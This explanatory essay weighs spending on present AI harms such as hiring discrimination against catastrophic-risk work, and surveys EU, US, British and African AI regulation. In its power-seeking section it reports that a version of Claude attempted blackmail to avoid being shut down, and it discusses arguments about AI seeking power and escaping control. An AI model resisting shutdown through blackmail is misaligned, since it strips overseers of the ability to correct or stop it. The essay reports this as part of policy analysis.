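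Some researchers have tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting someone switch it off. Suppose an agent can reach three different outcomes if it stays on and only one if it shuts down. If we shuffle the rewards among these four outcomes, shutdown gets the highest one only a quarter of the time. Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. A man who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having many possible crimes to choose from doesn't make him likely to commit one.

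He also reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is weak evidence because a model's answer to a question may not match its behaviour, as the studies of hidden bias found with much more ordinary decisions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) had already defended part of the argument. He shows formally that power is useful for most goals in at least one sense, but also that an observer often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing what the agent wants. Predictions of power-seeking become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people fear most. He says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

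Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer a similar objection from another critic, who noted that countries seek power without wiping each other out. They reply that countries deter one another because their strength is roughly comparable, but people may have no way to deter a vastly stronger AI. They add that one version of Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They also say their argument only needs instrumental convergence to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, not to prove that disaster is likely.

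People insure their houses without a convincing argument that there will be a fire. Thorstad gives good reasons to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe, but gaps in an argument for catastrophe don't show that the risk is below 0.24%, the level at which Jones's baseline stops supporting any spending. Someone who lowered their estimate of the risk from 5% to 1% after reading Thorstad would still want to spend a great deal.

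### Rights and budgets

Lives saved are a poor measure of many present harms. A bank that rejects a woman because of her religion wrongs her even if she gets a loan elsewhere the next day. If a biased hiring tool saved employers $10 million and cost the people it rejected $5 million in wages, the discrimination would still be wrong despite the net gain. Asking people how much they would pay to avoid discrimination or keep their messages private would undervalue poor people's rights, because poor people would offer less than rich ones.

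Greaves and MacAskill accept that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future. They deny, for example, that good long-term consequences could have justified the guillotine in the French Revolution. But they argue that choosing where to spend money rarely violates anyone's rights. This is convincing for a private donor, since a foundation doesn't discriminate against anyone by funding alignment research. It is less convincing for a government, which has a duty to protect people from discrimination by others and may fail in that duty if it doesn't enforce its own laws.

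Protecting rights still costs money. New York's agency would need more staff to check employers' audits properly, and no agency can investigate every complaint. A city can't decide whether to hire a hundredth investigator or its first expert on biological weapons just by knowing that discrimination violates a right. Governments make the same kind of choice when they divide money between courts and hospitals.

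Rights can still shape the budget. They are a reason to fund enough enforcement to give people who suffer discrimination a realistic chance of redress, even if an expected-value calculation favours spending the money elsewhere. They also restrict how a government may pursue safety, so it can't justify reading everyone's private messages just by multiplying a small probability of catastrophe by 8 billion lives. Some protections need little public money. For example, a welfare office can stop using a biased system, and a law can make companies pay for their own audits.

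### Diminishing returns

A problem is neglected if few people work on it relative to its size. The first money spent on a neglected problem usually does the most good, because researchers can start with the most promising projects. The table continues the earlier example with invented figures for the expected number of lives each additional $1 billion would save.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
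|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction programme | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Certain programme | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

With $4 billion to spend, the best split is $3 billion for the extinction programme and $1 billion for the certain programme. If every figure in the first row is ten times too high, the best split is $1 billion for the extinction programme and $3 billion for the certain programme, so both still get money.

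This argument for funding both fails if one counts 100 trillion future people at full value, because the returns to preventing extinction would have to fall about 50,000-fold before the certain programme got any money. Even so, Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their case, and aren't sure the case would hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the minimal longtermism that the usual arguments support from a more expansive kind, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

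AI safety is also less neglected than it was. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Coefficient Giving, under its old name, was the only major foundation focused on it and spent under $30 million a year. The foundation expects to commit more than 30 times as much in 2026. An extra million dollars therefore probably does less than it did in 2021, unless better AI systems have made the research much more productive. Spending is still tiny compared with 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, but the field could hardly use that much well next year because it has too few trained people.

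Some of the money should go to finding out what works. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such research could be worthwhile even if no current project does more good than distributing bednets, provided that later funders act on the results. The results would be useful to both sides of the dispute, because a finding that safety research achieves little would be a reason to move money to present harms.

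Money for safety also doesn't have to come from work on present harms. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. The answer can reverse under different assumptions, but at least 73% of one leading laboratory's computing costs in its 2026 accounts were for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the computing power should come from capability research. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily. Jones told Gilson that each has a reason to keep racing, because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A legislature could also use part of the revenue to enforce discrimination law.

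## Discrimination and catastrophe in European and American law

The European Union regulates discrimination by AI and the risk of an AI catastrophe in a single law, while American states pass a separate law for each. Rules against catastrophe are already in force in the EU and California, but the EU has postponed its main duties to prevent discrimination until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect.

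### One law for two concerns

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of duties for "high-risk" uses of AI and another for powerful models. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the duties for them mostly address near-term harm. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, has to manage the tool's risks, look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible.

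The other set applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a large impact, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition clearly covers biological weapons. It is less clear whether it covers a model that discriminates against millions of people, and this soon caused a dispute.

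### Four risks that developers must always assess

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to assess four risks for every model it covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
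- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the developer estimates each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, adds safeguards if it isn't, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model.

Early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The third draft, in March 2025, moved these to a list of optional risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reproduces the list, which included discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

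Civil society groups objected in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in the drafting, also objected. The most awkward objection for the Commission came from legislators who had negotiated the Act. They said in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they never meant these assessments to be voluntary.

The drafters replied that other laws, and the Act's own rules on high-risk uses, dealt with these risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains why that leaves gaps. The high-risk rules require a company that builds a hiring tool to reduce only the risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by supplying technical information. If the bias comes from the language model inside the tool, that company may be unable to fix it. The draft also didn't require the model's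 developer to share how it had looked for bias. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Karvonen and Marks's experiments on hiring give each side some support. If a hiring tool runs on Claude or GPT, only the model's developer could apply their edit to the model. But the bias mostly appeared when the prompt included details about the employer, and a developer can't test every employer's prompt. Preventing this kind of discrimination would probably require legal duties for both the developer and the employer.

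The drafters could also argue that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, while small, old models discriminate too. CDT answers that some research found larger models more prejudiced against African-American English, even as they got better at understanding it, and that one widely used model can spread a bias to every product built on it. The second point seems stronger to the extent that reach counts under the Act, but the wording allows either reading.

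Stix and Maas had warned that such agreements are brittle. Legislators with different fears could all vote for a law against "systemic risk", but they discovered how much they disagreed when someone had to list the risks.

The final Code didn't add discrimination to the four mandatory risks, but it does expect developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The human rights organisation WITNESS also welcomed the result in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, while noting that the Code is voluntary. The change is an improvement, but a developer can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its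 model and look no further, which it can't do with biological weapons.

Most leading developers signed the EU code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Developers that didn't sign must still comply with the AI Act.

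### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table shows the resulting timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers; new transparency duties |
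| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The duties for hiring, education and credit were originally due on 2 August 2026, as National Law Review notes, so the omnibus delayed them by 16 months. The European Union says it delayed them mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

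The Act's provisions on catastrophe therefore took effect sooner. The Commission can now demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission may not use these powers often. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice.

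This difference in speed is weak evidence that legislators cared more about catastrophe, because under the original timetable the duties for models were already due to start a year earlier. Those duties are also easier to introduce. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, one office supervises them, and the Code could stand in for missing standards. The high-risk duties apply to far more companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries.

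The delay still creates the gap CDT worried about. In March 2025 the Code's drafters left discrimination partly to the Act's high-risk rules, and 16 months later the EU postponed those rules. Until December 2027, someone rejected by a biased hiring tool has to rely mainly on data protection law and older anti-discrimination laws.

The gap will last longer for some tools. The high-risk duties won't cover a system already on the market when they start unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years under this exemption, which the delay extends to tools sold during an additional 16 months. Many tools will lose the exemption sooner, since replacing a tool's language model would probably count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

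The omnibus also strengthened some protections against near-term harm, including through a ban on sexual deepfakes that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the developer hasn't taken adequate precautions. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January after sexual images made with xAI's Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code's third draft had made assessing this risk optional, which suggests that a harm can be dropped from one set of requirements and still be banned by law, at least when it has obvious victims and causes a scandal.

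Another amendment makes discrimination easier to measure. European law tightly restricts the use of data about people's ethnicity, religion or health, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats groups differently. Missing data on race and sex was also a major weakness of the audits under New York City's Local Law 144. Companies in Europe may now use the restricted data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data won't do, provided that they protect the data, don't pass it on and delete it afterwards. The rule accepts a small loss of privacy to reduce discrimination, which is a trade-off between two near-term harms. But the amendment only permits this testing, and the Act won't require it for hiring tools until the high-risk duties begin.

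### Separate laws in the American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at catastrophe. Colorado's law concerns decisions about individuals.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
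| New York RAISE Act | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies that make or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Tell people about the AI, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | January 2027 |

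The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are the biggest difference among the three laws on catastrophe, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, while outsiders reading its published framework can learn only what the promises were.

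SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A hiring tool that cost applicants $1 billion in wages, spread over thousands of employers, wouldn't meet this definition. The definition also leaves out accumulative risk, so SB 53 covers only part of long-term risk.

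### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent their systems from discriminating, but it never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Then xAI challenged it, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It had passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

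The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the requirements to run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact every year (Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The remaining provisions mostly give rights to individuals. If AI materially influences a decision to turn someone down, the company has 30 days to describe the AI's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong information and ask for a human to reconsider.

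The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires whoever conducts that review to have the power to overturn the decision, to consider the original evidence and not to simply defer to the system. However, the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

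Individual rights work well against mistakes that one person can see, such as a wrong employment date, but badly against bias. Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a tool recommends 40% of the men but only 35% of the women. Without the bias, 25 more women would have been recommended, but all 325 rejected women get an explanation, and none of them can tell whether she is one of the 25. A careful reviewer might not know either, because a biased rejection, like Todd Baker's in Karvonen and Marks's study, may look suspicious only beside another candidate's result. A yearly assessment could have included that comparison.

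The new law keeps some of the old one's protections. Discrimination remains illegal under existing statutes, and companies must keep records for three years, which could help someone prove a case. A company can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its discrimination. Even this law could take effect late because xAI's lawsuit is still pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

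### Britain drops "Safety"

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has one of the best-known government bodies for testing advanced models. When the government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

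This is the clearest case of a government removing a near-term harm from an institution's work while keeping the long-term risks. The institute has since helped fund the Alignment Project, which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch cite as a sign of where money for AI research is going. Britain's equality law and data protection regulator still cover biased decisions, but without the institute's access to unreleased models.

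The institute still studied some near-term harms. Its researchers contributed to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and also found that a third of the British people surveyed had used AI for emotional support in the past year. So the government excluded bias in particular rather than near-term harms in general. Fraud and manipulation fit more easily under "security", and bias is more politically divisive.

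### African governments and distant developers

The EU can threaten to keep a model out of a very large market. Most African governments have much less influence over the companies that build advanced AI, and less money to supervise its use. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied what these governments say they want. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, published between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union.

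All 14 strategies put heavy emphasis on economic development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Attention to safety, which here includes ethics and governance, varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

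The risks the documents discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about what they call structural risks, which include concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as governance problems.

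One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments that still have to provide electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because some harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit laws that governments already know how to write.

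A government's influence probably matters as much. A regulator in Zambia can investigate a local bank for biased lending, but it can't easily make a Californian company test a model for loss of control. Africa accounts for under 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A government in that position can reasonably spend most of its effort on local harms, even if it takes catastrophe seriously. Iluobe and Selvan instead conclude that African governments should push harder for a place in international negotiations before others settle the rules. Governments can do both, since joining a negotiation through the African Union would require little of each country.

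The evidence is limited because Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by reading them, and because official statements are a poor guide to what governments do. Ethiopia's strategy got a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its leaders' speeches got a low one, and its prime minister has said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". The study also has no comparison group. Rating European and American strategies the same way would show whether African governments are less interested in catastrophe or whether most governments put growth first.

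Local expertise could help with both kinds of risk. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, partly because of the continent's many languages. People who can test whether a model gives false election information in Hausa could also test whether its safeguards against weapons assistance work in that language.

### Competition or a common opponent

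There is no sign that Colorado's legislators traded concern about discrimination for concern about catastrophe. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new law to several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and people worried about its costs, with many in the technology industry warning that companies would avoid the state. The Illinois legislature acted on both concerns, passing SB 315 and amending the state's Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

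Pressure to deregulate has also weakened rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes, although large majorities of Americans want stricter ones. California passed SB 53 only after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated that down to $1 million. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws threatens laws on both discrimination and catastrophe, though it singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism.

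So the two concerns do have a common opponent, but it hasn't opposed them equally. xAI accepted the EU's chapter on safety and security but went to court against Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp would expect this, since they think companies find distant risks more convenient than accountability for present ones. A simpler explanation is the number of businesses affected. The laws on catastrophe apply to a few very rich companies, some of which had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to employers, banks, insurers and landlords, who all had a reason to complain. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes fits this explanation better than the critics'. It addresses a present harm but passed quickly, perhaps because few ordinary businesses need to make such images.

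Direct competition is more likely inside agencies, where staff who work on one problem can't work on another. Britain's institute is one example, and the EU's AI Office could become another. The omnibus made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. From December 2027 it may have to check whether a company's model helps people make weapons and whether the same company's hiring tool discriminates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Without them, the office will have to choose which of the two investigations to delay.
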